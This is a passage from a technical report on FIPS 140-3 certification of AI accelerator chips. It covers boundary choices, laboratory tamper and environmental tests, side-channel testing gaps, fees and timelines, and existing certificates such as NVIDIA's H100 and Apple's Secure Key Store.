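A vendor can also keep a component inside the boundary but exempt it from the requirements. Guidance 2.3.D covers these excluded components. The underlying ISO rule allows an exclusion only if the component cannot interfere with or compromise the module's approved secure operation, and the vendor must identify any excluded components.

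A sub-chip module has less need for component exclusions because its cryptographic boundary already leaves out the HBM and most of the compute circuitry. The AMD and Apple policies list no excluded components. Exclusion matters more if a vendor submits the whole package or board as the module.

HBM would be difficult to exclude. A vendor might argue for exclusion by citing NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources*, which treats differences in the type and size of dynamic memory as irrelevant to security when several versions of a product share a certificate. NIST reasons that neither speed nor capacity affects cryptographic calculations. That reasoning applies to replacing one working memory with another, and does not cover an attacker who reads or changes the contents.

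The HBM may hold session keys, security firmware or data the module uses to make decisions. The test requirements in Schaffer would reveal such uses, because the vendor must identify the memory devices that contain each processor's code and data. The vendor must also supply a block diagram that labels every significant connection with the type of information it carries.

An NVIDIA advisory shows another link between HBM and security functions. When technicians permanently disable a faulty memory channel on a Hopper GPU, the measurements that attestation software checks change. Older drivers do not recognise the change and report a failed attestation. The state of the memory can therefore affect whether a GPU passes attestation, which makes it harder to argue that the HBM has nothing to do with secure operation. NVIDIA does not consider this behaviour a vulnerability, and it does not prove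 that the HBM holds secrets.

A vendor might still justify the exclusion if the root of trust kept its keys and firmware on the compute die, or encrypted them and checked them for changes whenever they returned from HBM. Encryption alone would hide the keys and firmware but might not stop an attacker from altering them. Even if the exclusion were justified, the model's weights would remain exposed because they are not SSPs.

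Voltage regulators hold no keys, but an attacker who controls one can use it to induce faults. NIST regards differences between power supplies as relevant to security, although the extra test only has to show that the module starts up and passes its self-tests. A vendor could reasonably argue for excluding the regulators if sensors on the compute die detected abnormal voltages and shut the chip down. Without such sensors, the regulators could compromise the module, so they would fail the ISO condition.

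Power stages, the components that switch and deliver current under a regulator's control, are better candidates because they usually only follow control signals and store no firmware. They still need the same protection against a manipulated supply. The regulator's controller deserves more scrutiny if software can change its voltage settings, because an attacker might then induce faults without touching the board.

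If the voltage regulators are outside the package, a vendor can avoid the exclusion question by drawing the cryptographic boundary at the package. Designs that move voltage conversion into the package would raise the question again.

### Three places to draw the boundary

The vendor could draw the physical boundary around the package, the accelerator board or a separate security chip:

| Physical boundary | Embodiment | Outside the boundary |
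|---|---|---|
| Accelerator package | Single-chip on current practice, though CMVP could call it multiple-chip embedded, especially at Level 4 | Board-mounted regulators, firmware flash, the host and other accelerators |
| Accelerator board | Multiple-chip embedded | The host computer, other boards and the cables or connectors between them |
| Separate security chip | Single-chip | The compute dies, HBM, regulators and the wires that connect the chip to the accelerator |

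Even with the package as the physical boundary, the vendor still has to choose how much of it to validate. It can submit only the root of trust, as a sub-chip module, or everything in the package, including the HBM and the interposer wiring. Two certificates with the same physical boundary could therefore cover very different amounts of hardware.

The firmware flash can safely remain outside the module if the module checks what it loads. Turin keeps part of its coprocessor's firmware in external flash. Code in permanent memory inside the package verifies the firmware's signature before the module becomes operational. An attacker can rewrite the flash, but the altered firmware should fail that check. The regulators are a greater concern, because the module has to withstand whatever voltage they supply.

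Among large modules, the accelerator board is the clearest to classify, because the standard gave expansion boards as an example of a multiple-chip embedded module. This module also includes the regulators, the flash and the wiring between them, all of which the vendor must either protect or justify excluding. If the board carries two accelerator packages, the module includes both. The vendor could not reuse the package's physical security results for the board, because NIST's equivalence rules do not allow a claim of physical equivalence between modules with different cryptographic boundaries.

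A separate security chip is the simplest module to validate. If it has a single die, the dispute over multi-die packages does not apply. One example is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores keys and signs measurements of a computer's state. The November list of modules under test includes a TPM from NSING Technologies.

The weakness of a separate security chip is its connection to the accelerator. An attacker might leave the chip intact and place a device on the wires, so that the chip receives false measurements and signs them with a genuine key. The attacker might also move the chip to another board. To prevent these attacks, the accelerator would have to authenticate itself to the security chip with its own secret, and that secret would be in the package, outside the certified boundary.

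## What validation testing involves

Validation begins when the vendor contracts with an accredited laboratory. Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a conference talk from the testing company Lightship Security, counted 23 worldwide. The vendor hands over design documents, source code and a version of the product that will not change during testing. For hardware above Level 1, the vendor must also supply samples that the laboratory may break.

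### Algorithms and random numbers

CMVP accepts a module only when its algorithms, and any noise source it uses to generate random numbers, have already passed separate checks.

The Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP) checks the algorithms by comparing the implementation's outputs for a set of test inputs with the known correct answers. This catches programming errors, but an implementation that always gives the right answer can still leak its key through its power consumption.

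The noise source matters because an attacker can guess keys made from predictable numbers, however strong the enclosure. CMVP has issued separate certificates for these sources since April 2022. According to NIST's management manual, the applicant submits a report explaining how the source meets the relevant NIST standard, along with raw output from the source, which a software tool assesses statistically. Two CMVP reviewers then check the documents. Another module can use the same certificate only if the source is portable to it, which generally requires an identical environment.

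Since April 2026, NIST has strongly recommended that vendors evaluate physical noise sources under several operating conditions, and it will require this after 31 December 2026. An accelerator vendor would probably need measurements from both a cold, idle die and a hot, fully loaded one.

### Laboratory work

The test standard, ISO/IEC 24759, breaks the requirements into short assertions. Under each one, it lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must take. The laboratory must answer every test item separately, without referring the reader to an answer elsewhere. If the laboratory finds a fault, the vendor corrects the module or its documents and submits them again. Lawlor warns vendors that the programme requires complete conformance.

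Much of this work is reading documents, inspecting source code and running the module. NIST is trying to automate some of it, but its *Test Evidence Workstream* excludes physical tests from the project. It gives the example of trying to remove a tamper-evident sticker without leaving a mark, which a person has to do. Automation may therefore shorten the wait more for software vendors than for accelerator vendors.

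The laboratory can test the module at its own site or the vendor's. Testing at the vendor's site would probably suit a liquid-cooled accelerator, which needs pumps and a large power supply to run at full load.

### The two public lists

A module under contract can appear on CMVP's "implementation under test" list. Listing is voluntary, and CMVP removes entries after 18 months, so a vendor missing from the list may still have a module in testing. Lawlor reported 243 modules from about 100 vendors on this list in September 2025.

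When the laboratory finishes, it sends its report to CMVP, and the module moves to the "modules in process" list. This list covers only submissions that lead to a new certificate, so a firmware fix that updates an existing certificate does not appear on it.

The review then runs as follows:

1. The submission waits until a reviewer is free. CMVP may make a quick check at this point and return a poor report, which keeps its place in the queue.
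2. Reviewers read the report and send comments to the laboratory.
3. The laboratory consults the vendor, answers the comments and resubmits the package. This step repeats until the reviewers have no more comments.
4. CMVP confirms the final details, assigns a certificate number and publishes the entry with its security policy.

CMVP puts a submission on hold if the laboratory takes more than 90 days to answer comments. After 180 days without an answer or an accepted excuse, CMVP drops the module. It may also drop a module that has not finished within two years of the start of review, and the vendor then has to start again and pay another fee.

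The reviewers generally work from the laboratory's report rather than repeating the physical attacks, so the quality of a physical rating depends heavily on the laboratory's tester.

### Fees and waiting times

CMVP's fees cover the review and are separate from whatever the laboratory charges. NIST (2026) lists these rates from 1 January 2026:

| Submission | Standard fee | Possible extra fee |
|---|---|---|
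| New module, Level 1 | $16,000 | $3,000 |
| New module, Level 2 | $17,000 | $4,000 |
| New module, Level 3 | $17,500 | $4,000 |
| New module, Level 4 | $19,000 | $4,000 |
| Update with limited security changes | $5,500 | $1,500 |
| Most smaller changes | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| New noise source | $5,500 | $1,500 |

The extra fee applies when a report is unusually complex or poor. In October 2020, the fee for a new module was $8,000 at Level 1 and $10,000 at every other level, so the rates have roughly doubled. The Canadian centre does not charge a fee.

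The vendor of a new Level 3 module with its own noise source would thus pay NIST at least $23,000. Laboratories do not usually publish their prices, and Lawlor says only that the fees "can be significant". The $1,500 difference between Levels 3 and 4 matters little to a vendor choosing between them, because designing and manufacturing a tamper detection envelope would cost far more.

In October 2025, Lawlor estimated that a typical Level 1 validation took about a year on one slide and 13 to 15 months on another, including only two to four months of testing. CMVP had about 15 staff for 236 modules in process, and it had issued seven validations in August and September. It planned a narrower review for some simple modules, such as Level 1 software, and hoped this would cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026.

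CMVP seems to have come close. NIST's list for 30 November 2026 has 181 modules, and few of them are waiting for a reviewer:

| Stage | Modules |
|---|---|
| Waiting for payment | 3 |
| Waiting for review | 13 |
| In review | 69 |
| Comments with the laboratory | 52 |
| Comments with CMVP | 19 |
| Waiting for a resubmission | 13 |
| Final checks | 3 |
| Details not displayed | 9 |

Of the 13 modules waiting for review, nine had joined the queue since 28 October. The other four were SK hynix storage drives that had been there since 2025, and the list includes no reason for their longer wait. Among the modules already under review, the one that had been there longest entered that stage on 30 July, four months earlier.

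Much of the remaining delay is on the vendors' side. Nearly a third of the displayed modules were waiting for laboratories to answer comments, including a Cisco router module that had been waiting since January. Payment can also take time. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026), from a site that records the list daily, shows an Apricorn module spending 16 days in the payment stage in April.

A vendor submitting an ordinary hardware module now might reasonably plan for about a year from contract to certificate. An accelerator package could take longer. Lawlor advises vendors to avoid non-standard designs and formal requests for guidance where possible, but a vendor seeking a ruling on whether its package is a single chip would have a non-standard design and be making a formal request.

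### Tests of seals and hard coatings

The physical tests mostly use workshop tools. NIST's manual suggests craft knives, dental picks and mirrors, small screwdrivers, pliers, a razor saw, a hammer, chisels, files, a heat gun and spray coolant. It also lists a rotary tool with drilling and grinding bits, a temperature chamber and a variable power supply. For the opacity test, it suggests a magnifying glass and a strong lamp.

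The listed tools are only examples, and a laboratory may choose its own equipment. But the list includes no equipment for semiconductor work, such as an X-ray machine, an electron microscope or a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire individual connections inside a chip. An accelerator manufacturer's failure-analysis laboratory is likely to be much better equipped than the laboratory testing its product.

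CMVP's implementation guidance explains how to use such tools on particular protections. Under Guidance 7.3.A, which covers tamper-evident seals, the tester tries to remove a seal and reapply it without leaving a trace. If the tester succeeds, the seal fails. NIST lists a heat gun, coolant, and gloves and goggles for chemical testing, which suggests that testers try to soften, freeze or dissolve the adhesive as well as peel it.

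The test result depends on the tester's skill and on how many seals the tester has to practise on. The owner of a large data centre would have far more seals than a laboratory.

Guidance 7.3.B covers hard coatings and potting materials. The tester probes the material, tries to pry it off and flexes the module, using "moderately aggressive" force. The tester does this at the extremes of the vendor's declared temperature range. If the tester can expose the circuitry without seriously damaging the module, the coating fails.

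This test excludes drilling and grinding, probably because no practical coating can stop a determined attacker from drilling through it, and a sealed module at Level 3 does not have to detect drilling. Few epoxy-potted products could pass without this exclusion.

The 7.3.B test excludes the attack that matters most for a governed accelerator, which is drilling a narrow hole to a single connection. A coating might pass every part of the test and still give way to a cheap hobby drill in minutes. A Level 3 coating certificate is therefore evidence of resistance to hand tools but not to power tools.

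### Tests of Level 4 envelopes

Testers must use power tools on a tamper detection envelope, because the Level 4 requirement specifically includes drilling and grinding. They first need the vendor's drawings to look for weak places such as seams, corners and cable exits. They can then load test keys into a working module, attack the envelope and check whether the module has erased the keys.

Each successful tamper response may well use up a sample, because the attack damages the sensing layer. The laboratory can therefore try only a limited number of places and methods, and an envelope that detects every drill the laboratory tries might still miss a finer one.

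For a single chip at Level 4, the test concerns the coating instead, and the laboratory has to consider solvents as well as prying.

Level 4 also requires protection against induced faults. NIST's suggested tools include a power supply that can create abnormal voltages, but no laser or electromagnetic pulse generator. Readers can find out which fault attacks a Level 4 module was tested against only from the laboratory's report, which is not normally public.

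### Tests of temperature and voltage

When a module has environmental failure protection (EFP), the laboratory tests the sensors. It can bring the temperature or voltage close to the limit of the module's normal range to confirm that the module still works, then past the limit to check that it shuts down or zeroises.

In environmental failure testing (EFT), the alternative at Level 3, the laboratory moves the temperature or voltage progressively further from normal and checks that nothing the module does compromises its security. FIPS 140-2 set the temperature range for this test at −100°C to +200°C, far beyond what most products would encounter in use. Its voltage test included reversing the polarity of the supply.

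These tests change conditions gradually, whereas an attacker would often change them abruptly. A slow sensor may miss a voltage drop lasting a few billionths of a second, and a gradual test may not reveal this weakness. A pass is therefore good evidence that the module can cope with a failing power supply or cooling system, but weaker evidence that it can withstand deliberate glitches.

On 20 November 2026, NIST issued guidance 7.4.A, "Environmental Testing". NIST's announcement gives only the title, but the number matches the part of the ISO clause on environmental failure, so the guidance most likely covers how laboratories carry out EFP and EFT. Modules certified before that date were tested without it. A vendor preparing an accelerator now should ask its laboratory whether 7.4.A changes the temperatures, voltages or number of samples. It should also ask when the guidance takes effect,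 because CMVP gives vendors a transition period for some guidance.

Guidance 7.A, "Reusability of Physical Security Test Evidence", dates from 2 September 2025. NIST's announcement gives only the title, which implies that a laboratory may sometimes rely on earlier physical tests when it assesses another module. That could save an accelerator vendor a good deal of repeat testing if several products share the same lid, adhesive and substrate. Results for a package probably would not transfer to the board that carries it, because the two have different cryptographic boundaries.

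### Side channels

Laboratories still have no approved standard for testing modules against non-invasive attacks, also called side-channel attacks. The ISO text leaves each validation authority to set its own test metrics for how much leakage a module may show. NIST reserved a publication, SP 800-140F, for the CMVP's metrics.

CMVP does not appear to have approved any test metrics for side-channel protections. Under its guidance 12.A, vendors describe these protections in the area for "mitigation of other attacks" until SP 800-140F contains requirements. NIST's log of guidance changes shows no revision of 12.A between July 2023 and November 2026, so it very probably still applies.

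NIST's *Area 8 Tables* already list three test items that apply at every level, a fourth that applies only at Level 3 and a fifth that applies only at Level 4. The metrics would presumably be used in the items for Levels 3 and 4. The tables also allow the whole area to be marked as not applicable to a module.

The overall level excludes areas that do not apply, so a module can be rated Level 3 or even Level 4 without any laboratory having measured its leakage. Some certified modules do have strong protections against leakage, and their security policies may describe them. But a buyer cannot infer this from the overall level, because two modules with the same rating could differ enormously in how well they limit leakage.

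The omission is serious for a governed accelerator because the owner can run the chip for months, request as many signed reports as the firmware allows and record the power consumption each time. If the boundary is the package, the voltage regulators are outside it, and the owner can conveniently measure there without touching any protected surface. A regulatory agency would have to commission a separate evaluation. ISO/IEC 17825 describes test methods for this, and Lawlor expects demand for side-channel and fault resistance to grow, especially at the higher levels.

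### Changes after certification

A normal certificate lasts five years. CMVP has also issued two-year interim certificates, for which it relied more on the laboratory's work and did less checking of its own.

CMVP can act before the sunset date if someone finds a flaw. It investigates with the laboratory, then revokes the certificate, adds a caveat or takes no action. Grounds for revocation include false information in the original submission and a security flaw, typically one that requires a code change to fix.

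Products change much more often than every five years, so NIST's manual offers several shorter routes for revalidation. The main ones for hardware are:

- **Changes that do not affect security.** The laboratory confirms this independently and repeats any tests that the change could affect.
- **Changes to the physical enclosure.** atsec's *FIPS newsletter* (2020) described this route as covering modifications "only to the physical enclosure", with no change in how the module operates.
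- **Fixes for published vulnerabilities.** CMVP normally removes the vulnerable version from the certificate once it has validated the corrected one.
- **Limited security changes.** The vendor can use an update if no more than 30% of the module's security features change. The laboratory calculates the share separately for algorithms, SSPs, security services, self-tests and security states. Changing two out of ten services, for example, counts as 20%.
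- **Moving a security block to another chip.** A sub-chip module that has already passed in one chip can move to a new one if its security functions stay the same.

Anything beyond these limits needs a full submission. Updates with limited security changes join the same queue as new modules. CMVP handles smaller changes separately and expects to finish them sooner. A vendor can also use an update to renew the sunset date of an unchanged module.

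Once CMVP validates a fix for a vulnerability, accelerators still running the old firmware are usually no longer validated, even though their hardware is unchanged. A regulator that required validated accelerators would therefore need to set a deadline for installing updates.

For most of these routes, a vendor that changes laboratories must give the new laboratory the earlier physical test report. Lawlor therefore advises vendors to make sure the original contract gives them access to all their test reports.

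### An accelerator package at Level 3

Suppose a vendor submits a package with two compute dies, eight HBM stacks and a root of trust on one of the compute dies, and CMVP accepts it as a single chip. A metal lid covers the dies, and hard, opaque epoxy fills the gaps beneath it. The module under test is the root of trust, but the physical tests apply to the outside of the whole package.

The vendor must first declare a temperature range, which might run from −40°C in an unheated warehouse to 105°C under full load. A narrower range would make the hardness test easier, but customers would expect to be able to ship the chip safely in a cold aircraft hold.

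No public rule sets the number of samples. The laboratory would probably want at least one package for prying and probing at each temperature extreme, another at room temperature, a few for the environmental tests, and some spares. A reasonable guess is six to ten packages, most of which would not work afterwards. Each could sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so the cost would be noticeable but small compared with the cost of developing the chip.

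The vendor might offer packages that failed factory inspection. These could be used for some hardness checks, but the requirement is that removing the covering should wreck the chip, and the tester can confirm this only with a package that worked beforehand.

The tester heats a package to 105°C and tries to lift the lid with a blade. The package fails if the lid comes off and the epoxy peels away with the dies still working, but passes if the dies crack. This may be the hardest test to pass. Lid adhesives are often slightly flexible because metal and substrate expand at different rates, and computer enthusiasts routinely remove the lids from ordinary processors without harming them. The vendor therefore wants a bond strong enough that the silicon breaks first, but that also survives years of heating and cooling.

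The epoxy is more likely to chip at −40°C. The tester probes its edges and flexes the package to see whether a piece breaks off and exposes working circuitry. The tester does not drill through the lid or grind the package down from below, although both would be obvious attacks for a well-equipped owner.

For the environmental tests, the vendor chooses between environmental failure protection (EFP), which relies on sensors, and environmental failure testing (EFT). Accelerators already monitor their temperature and shut down when they overheat, so EFP may be fairly easy for high temperatures. The vendor would still have to show that the shutdown covers the root of trust and that software elsewhere on the chip cannot disable it. Voltage would take more work because several supplies enter the package from regulators outside the boundary, and the laboratory may need to vary each of them.

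If the package passes every test, it earns Level 3 for physical security. Its overall level could still be lower, and the testing would not have measured its side-channel leakage.

The vendor will soon want to change something. These are the most likely consequences:

| Change | Probable route | NIST fee | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM from a new supplier | Change that does not affect security | $2,500 | Repeated if the covering is affected |
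| New lid or adhesive | Change to the physical enclosure | $2,500 | Repeated for the new covering |
| Firmware fix for a published vulnerability | Vulnerability fix | $2,500 | Usually none |
| Revised root of trust, within the 30% limits | Update | $5,500 | Repeated if the covering or environmental protections are affected |
| Same root of trust in a new accelerator | Move to another chip | $2,500 | Level 1 only |
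| New accelerator that must keep Level 3 | Probably a full submission | $17,500 if Level 3 overall | Full set, unless guidance 7.A allows reuse |

Under NIST's equivalence tables, a change in the type or size of dynamic memory can be documented with only a parts list, but the tables do not cover physical security. If the new supplier's memory stack has a different height, it could change how the lid sits or how much epoxy lies beneath it, so the laboratory would have to decide whether the old hardness results still apply. The parts list is also sufficient only if the HBM holds no keys or security firmware in readable form.

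The next generation of accelerator is the more expensive problem. NIST's rules for moving a sub-chip module to a new chip require the laboratory to address physical security there at Level 1. A vendor that moved its module this way would apparently keep the root of trust's functional validation but lose the Level 3 physical rating. Keeping that rating would probably require a full submission for every new package. A new generation arrives every year or two, and testing and review take about a year for each, so an accelerator could lack a certificate for much of the time that it is the newest product on the market.

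## Certificates held by AI accelerators and similar chips

NVIDIA's H100, certified at overall Level 2, is the clearest example of an AI accelerator with a FIPS 140-3 certificate. Apple's phone processors have reached Level 3 for physical security in a fairly ordinary chip package, while AMD's much larger server processors have stayed at Level 1. These ratings record what vendors applied for and passed, so a low rating is not strong evidence that a chip could not meet a higher level.

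### NVIDIA's H100

Corsec, the consultancy that guided NVIDIA through certification, gives the certificate number as 5446. Since the overall level is the lowest area rating, the H100 must have at least Level 2 for physical security.

The overall level doesn't show where NVIDIA drew the module's boundary. NVIDIA sells the H100 both as a plug-in card and as a board for specially designed servers, and the module's name, "H100 Tensor Core GPU", could refer to the package or to everything on the board. The package seems more likely, because choosing the board would have required NVIDIA to cover or seal the voltage regulators and other exposed parts as well.

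A regulator that wanted to rely on certificate 5446 should look for four things in its security policy:

- the physical security rating;
- the boundary and whatever covers it;
- the embodiment, which would show whether CMVP counted a compute die and its HBM as one chip;
- the instructions for inspecting the module.

If the inspection instructions call for checking the lid for evidence of tampering, an inspector has to take the accelerator out of service and remove its heatsink or cold plate. This is feasible for a sample of accelerators but slow for every accelerator in a data centre with tens of thousands.

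The H100 also has protections inside the silicon. According to NVIDIA, its GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the V100, and the next two generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old versions, and countermeasures against fault injection. Hopper, the H100's generation, added a root of trust on the die and a startup process that measures the firmware so an outside party can check it. These features make it harder to run altered firmware. The standard requires protection against induced faults only at Level 4, so a Level 2 certificate is not evidence that the fault countermeasures work.

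### From first listing to certificate

The H100 received its certificate about 29 months after its first known listing. Archived CMVP lists show most of the steps. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2025), taken on 21 August, lists the H100 as under test since February 2024. The sec-certs copy from 1 December 2025 still lists it as under test, but with a new start date. By July 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), the laboratory had answered CMVP's comments and CMVP was considering the answers.

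Corsec gives no date for certificate 5446. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* page dates certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026 and certificate 5461 to 5 August. CMVP assigns numbers at the end of its review, so 5446 most likely dates from the same few days.

| Date | Status of the H100 |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2024 | Listed as under test |
| 25 August 2025 | New start date on the same list |
| 30 November 2025 | Still under test |
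| 25 July 2026 | CMVP considering the laboratory's answers |
| 28 July to 5 August 2026 | Certificate, most likely |

The new start date probably means that the H100's entry expired and NVIDIA listed the GPU again, not that NVIDIA started again with a different product. CMVP's rule is to remove entries from the under-test list after 18 months, and the H100 reached that limit on 22 August 2025, three days before the new date. It was also the oldest entry on the August list. CMVP has not applied the limit consistently since then, as several entries from March 2024 were still on the list in November 2026.

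The H100 spent at least 21 of the 29 months in testing before it reached CMVP, and less than eight in review there. A GPU vendor would therefore gain more from better preparation than from a shorter queue at CMVP. Some of NVIDIA's delay may have come from being early, since few laboratories are likely to have tested a GPU of this kind before.

The certificate came more than two years after NVIDIA announced the H100's successor, the B200. A rule that allowed only validated accelerators would have excluded the H100 for the whole time it was NVIDIA's leading product.

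### Other accelerators on the lists

NVIDIA has another module in progress, the "Vera PSC Cryptographic Module". NVIDIA (2025) uses PSC to mean Platform Security Controller, a security engine embedded in some of its hardware. Vera is the general-purpose server processor that NVIDIA pairs with its Rubin GPUs. The module is probably a security block inside that processor, so a certificate for it would not cover the GPU.

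sec-certs records the Vera module entering CMVP's payment stage on 21 August 2026 and the queue for a reviewer four days later. Its review began on 16 September and was still under way on 6 November. The 22-day wait for a reviewer was short by earlier standards: sec-certs shows a security engine from Amazon's Nitro cards waiting 329 days from May 2025. The public entry for Vera gives no security level.

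No other AI accelerator appears by name. The under-test list that NIST (2026) updated on 28 November has no NVIDIA entry and does not name Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, Intel's Gaudi or AMD's Instinct. The July list of modules in process also omits NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

The companies behind these accelerators do have other hardware on the lists:

- **Google** had five modules under test in November, all dated 25 February 2026. They include a random number generator, an inline encryption engine and a block for encryption and compression.
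- **Intel** had modules with some of the same names, dated July 2025, as well as security modules for several generations of PC processor.
- **Amazon** had two Nitro modules for networking and storage, plus several versions of the HSM behind its key management service.
- **AMD** had its Versal programmable chips under test. In July 2026, CMVP was also reviewing security coprocessors for two of AMD's PC processors, "Granite Ridge" and "Phoenix2".

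Most of these modules encrypt stored data or network traffic, or manage the keys for doing so, and government customers usually need validated cryptography for this work. Accelerators have needed it less because, until recently, few encrypted anything themselves. With the H100, NVIDIA introduced confidential computing, which encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPU. That may be why NVIDIA chose the H100 to submit for validation.

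Absence from the lists is weak evidence that an accelerator is not in testing. The vendor and the laboratory choose whether to list a module, as NIST's *Modules In Process* page explains, so Blackwell could be in testing now without any public trace. Details were withheld for 14 of the 245 entries on the July list of modules in process, and for one of the 226 entries on the November list of modules under test. A vendor may also submit a security block under a name that does not mention the accelerator containing it.

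### Apple's key store at physical Level 3

The physical security rating of Apple's Secure Key Store in the A13, A14 and A15 processors is the best evidence that an ordinary chip package can reach Level 3. The key store's protection includes hardened resin but no tamper-sensing enclosure.

Apple appears to consider the rating worth keeping. It submitted new versions of the key store labeled "SL2/PHY3", or a slight variant, in December 2024 and October 2025, and two more on 16 October 2026. These later entries list target ratings. An entry's disappearance from a list does not by itself show whether that version earned a certificate.

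Apple's key store and the H100 are both Level 2 overall, so a table of overall levels would put them together. They could have the same physical rating, or they could differ considerably in how hard they are to open.

An accelerator vendor cannot copy Apple's package unchanged. A phone processor uses a few watts and needs no cold plate, so resin can cover surfaces that an accelerator needs for cooling. An accelerator package is also many times larger. Apple's certificate does show that a chip need not be a purpose-built security device for laboratories to accept it at Level 3.

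### A large processor with a very small module

AMD's server processors are closer to accelerators in size and power, but their certificates cover much less. AMD (2025) describes the module in its EPYC 9000 series processors code-named Genoa, the generation before Turin. The largest Genoa packages contain twelve compute dies and an input/output die. In the security policy, AMD classifies the whole package as a single chip, as it does in the Turin policy, and rates it Level 1 for physical security.

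The module consists of one piece of firmware and the circuits for two algorithms. It only checks the signature on a database of keys when the server starts, then unloads itself from memory. Even the processor that runs the non-cryptographic part of the firmware is outside the cryptographic boundary.

The only sensitive security parameter in Genoa's module is a public key, which the module receives at startup and loses when the power goes off. Because the module holds no secrets, a stronger covering would add little protection to the keys inside. A governed accelerator, by contrast, would have to hold a private identity key for years.

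AMD also tells operators that they do not need to do anything to maintain the module's physical security. This is reasonable at Level 1, where the only covering is a standard sealing coat. But a buyer who saw "AMD EPYC" and "FIPS 140-3 validated" together could easily assume that someone had tested the processor's resistance to attack.

### Versal, Marvell and Intel

AMD's Versal entry could eventually provide a closer comparison with accelerators. Versal is a family of programmable chips, some with dedicated AI circuits and some with HBM in the package. The entry has been on the under-test list since 19 August 2025, but it doesn't list a level or specific models, so it may not include the ones with HBM.

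Two Marvell entries do name a level in their titles, the "eHSM32 Level 3" and "eHSM64 Level 3" embedded hardware security modules. Level 3 is the level Marvell hopes to achieve, and both modules had been under test for 32 months by late November 2026. Marvell designs custom AI chips for cloud companies as well as networking chips, so a certified Level 3 module could matter for accelerators, although the entries do not connect these modules to any AI product.

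Intel's PC processors may do more than any of these to settle how CMVP treats complex packages. Lunar Lake processors are laid out like a small accelerator, with logic dies on a silicon base and memory chips in the same package. Their security module has been under test since 16 January 2026. The older Meteor Lake processors also have several dies on a silicon base, but no memory in the package. Their module was already waiting for a CMVP reviewer in July.

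If Intel classifies these packages as single-chip in its policies, an accelerator vendor will have a better precedent than Turin, whose dies communicate through the substrate. A low physical security level would weaken the precedent, as with Turin.

### Caliptra

In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors and accelerators. A shared design is attractive for AI governance because outside experts can examine the same root of trust in chips from competing companies.

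The name Caliptra does not appear among the displayed entries on the November 2026 list of modules under test or the July list of modules in process. A chip maker could still have submitted a module containing Caliptra under another name.

A physical security rating depends on laboratory tests of a particular chip's covering, so a design cannot earn one by itself. Two accelerators with identical Caliptra circuits could receive different physical levels. Vendors might be able to reuse the functional tests, but each vendor seeking physical Level 3 would probably have to have its own package tested.

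The main chips compared here are at very different stages:

| Module | Stage | Level |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Certified | 2 overall, so physical 2 or higher |
| Apple Secure Key Store, A13 to A15 | Certified | Physical 3 |
| AMD coprocessor, Genoa | Certified | 1 overall, physical 1 |
| Apple Secure Key Store, OS 27 | Under test since October 2026 | Target of 2 overall, physical 3 |
| Marvell eHSM32 and eHSM64 | Under test since March 2024 | Target of 3 |
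| AMD Versal | Under test since August 2025 | Not public |
| Intel Lunar Lake module | Under test since January 2026 | Not public |
| NVIDIA Vera PSC | In review on 6 November 2026 | Not public |
| Caliptra | No entry under that name | None |

### The level a vendor chooses

The H100's certificate does not establish Level 2 as the highest level a GPU can achieve. Vendors choose which level to attempt, and they have little reason to pay for more than their customers require. Large accelerators mostly run in guarded data centres, where buyers want protection against outsiders and few would pay extra for a chip that also resists tampering by its owner.

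Motorola Solutions, which makes radios for police and emergency services, illustrates how much the choice of security level depends on the market. The July sec-certs snapshot has two pairs of entries for its Advanced Crypto Engine, each with one entry labelled "Security Level 2" and one labelled "Security Level 3". The names do not show how much the hardware differs within a pair, but someone who saw only the Level 2 entries would underestimate the security level Motorola was aiming for.

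The public record also omits failed attempts. If a vendor tried for Level 3, failed the coating test and settled for Level 2, its certificate would look like that of a vendor that never tried. The H100 may have spent at least 21 months in testing because NVIDIA attempted a higher level and abandoned it, but firmware changes, incomplete documents or low priority at NVIDIA could equally explain the time.

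The physical rating on certificate 5446 would be more informative than the overall level. A rating of 3 would show that NVIDIA's hardware had already passed the tests for a hard coating or strong enclosure. A rating of 2 would be slight evidence that accelerators have difficulty meeting Level 3, because Apple has claimed a higher physical rating with an overall level of 2, and NVIDIA might have done the same if Level 3 had been easy to meet. It would still be unclear whether the obstacle was engineering or a lack of customer demand.

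## How Level 3 and Level 4 modules have been built

The vendors that aim for Levels 3 and 4 mostly make HSMs for customers such as banks and governments. Their devices are smaller and run cooler than an AI accelerator, but they show how engineers have used coatings, sensors and erasable memory to meet the standard's broadly worded requirements. IBM has the longest record at Level 4, with a line of plug-in cryptographic cards that began in the late 1990s.

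### IBM's cards from the 4758 to the 4770

The IBM 4758 was the first product to reach Level 4 under FIPS 140-1, according to Tech Monitor. It was a small computer on a card that handled cryptographic work for its host server. IBM claimed that the card erased its secrets whenever it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive cold or heat.

Sean Smith and Steve Weingart, who worked on the card at IBM, describe its envelope in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (1999). From the inside out, it has these parts:

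1. Several layers of flexible sheet, each carrying a grid of fine conductors, go around the electronics like wrapping paper.
2. Power and data leave through a thin flat cable that passes between the folds, so the envelope needs no hole for a connector.
3. Potting material covers the wrapped package. The conductors are non-metallic and closely resemble the potting, so an attacker has trouble finding them, or removing the potting without damaging them.
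4. A grounded metal shield around the outside reduces the electromagnetic signals that escape.

A circuit inside the envelope erases the memory that holds the secrets if it detects an electrical change within a layer or contact between layers. A battery powers both the circuit and the memory when the server is off.

The temperature and radiation sensors protect the erasure. Static memory normally loses its contents when it loses power, but very cold memory can keep them for a while, and both cold and X-rays can leave traces of old values. An attacker who froze the card first might cut into it, set off the alarm and still read the key. The sensors prevent this by triggering erasure before the memory is cold enough to retain the key.

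IBM also sold Level 3 versions of the 4758. Cryptsoft, whose website has copies of old validation records, lists one from November 1999. It had Level 4 ratings for its specification and interfaces but only Level 3 for physical security, which kept its overall level at 3. In the Level 3 version of the follow-on hardware, the main sensor was a contact on the cover instead of a conductive mesh. Lifting the cover would have set it off, but drilling through the cover might not have.

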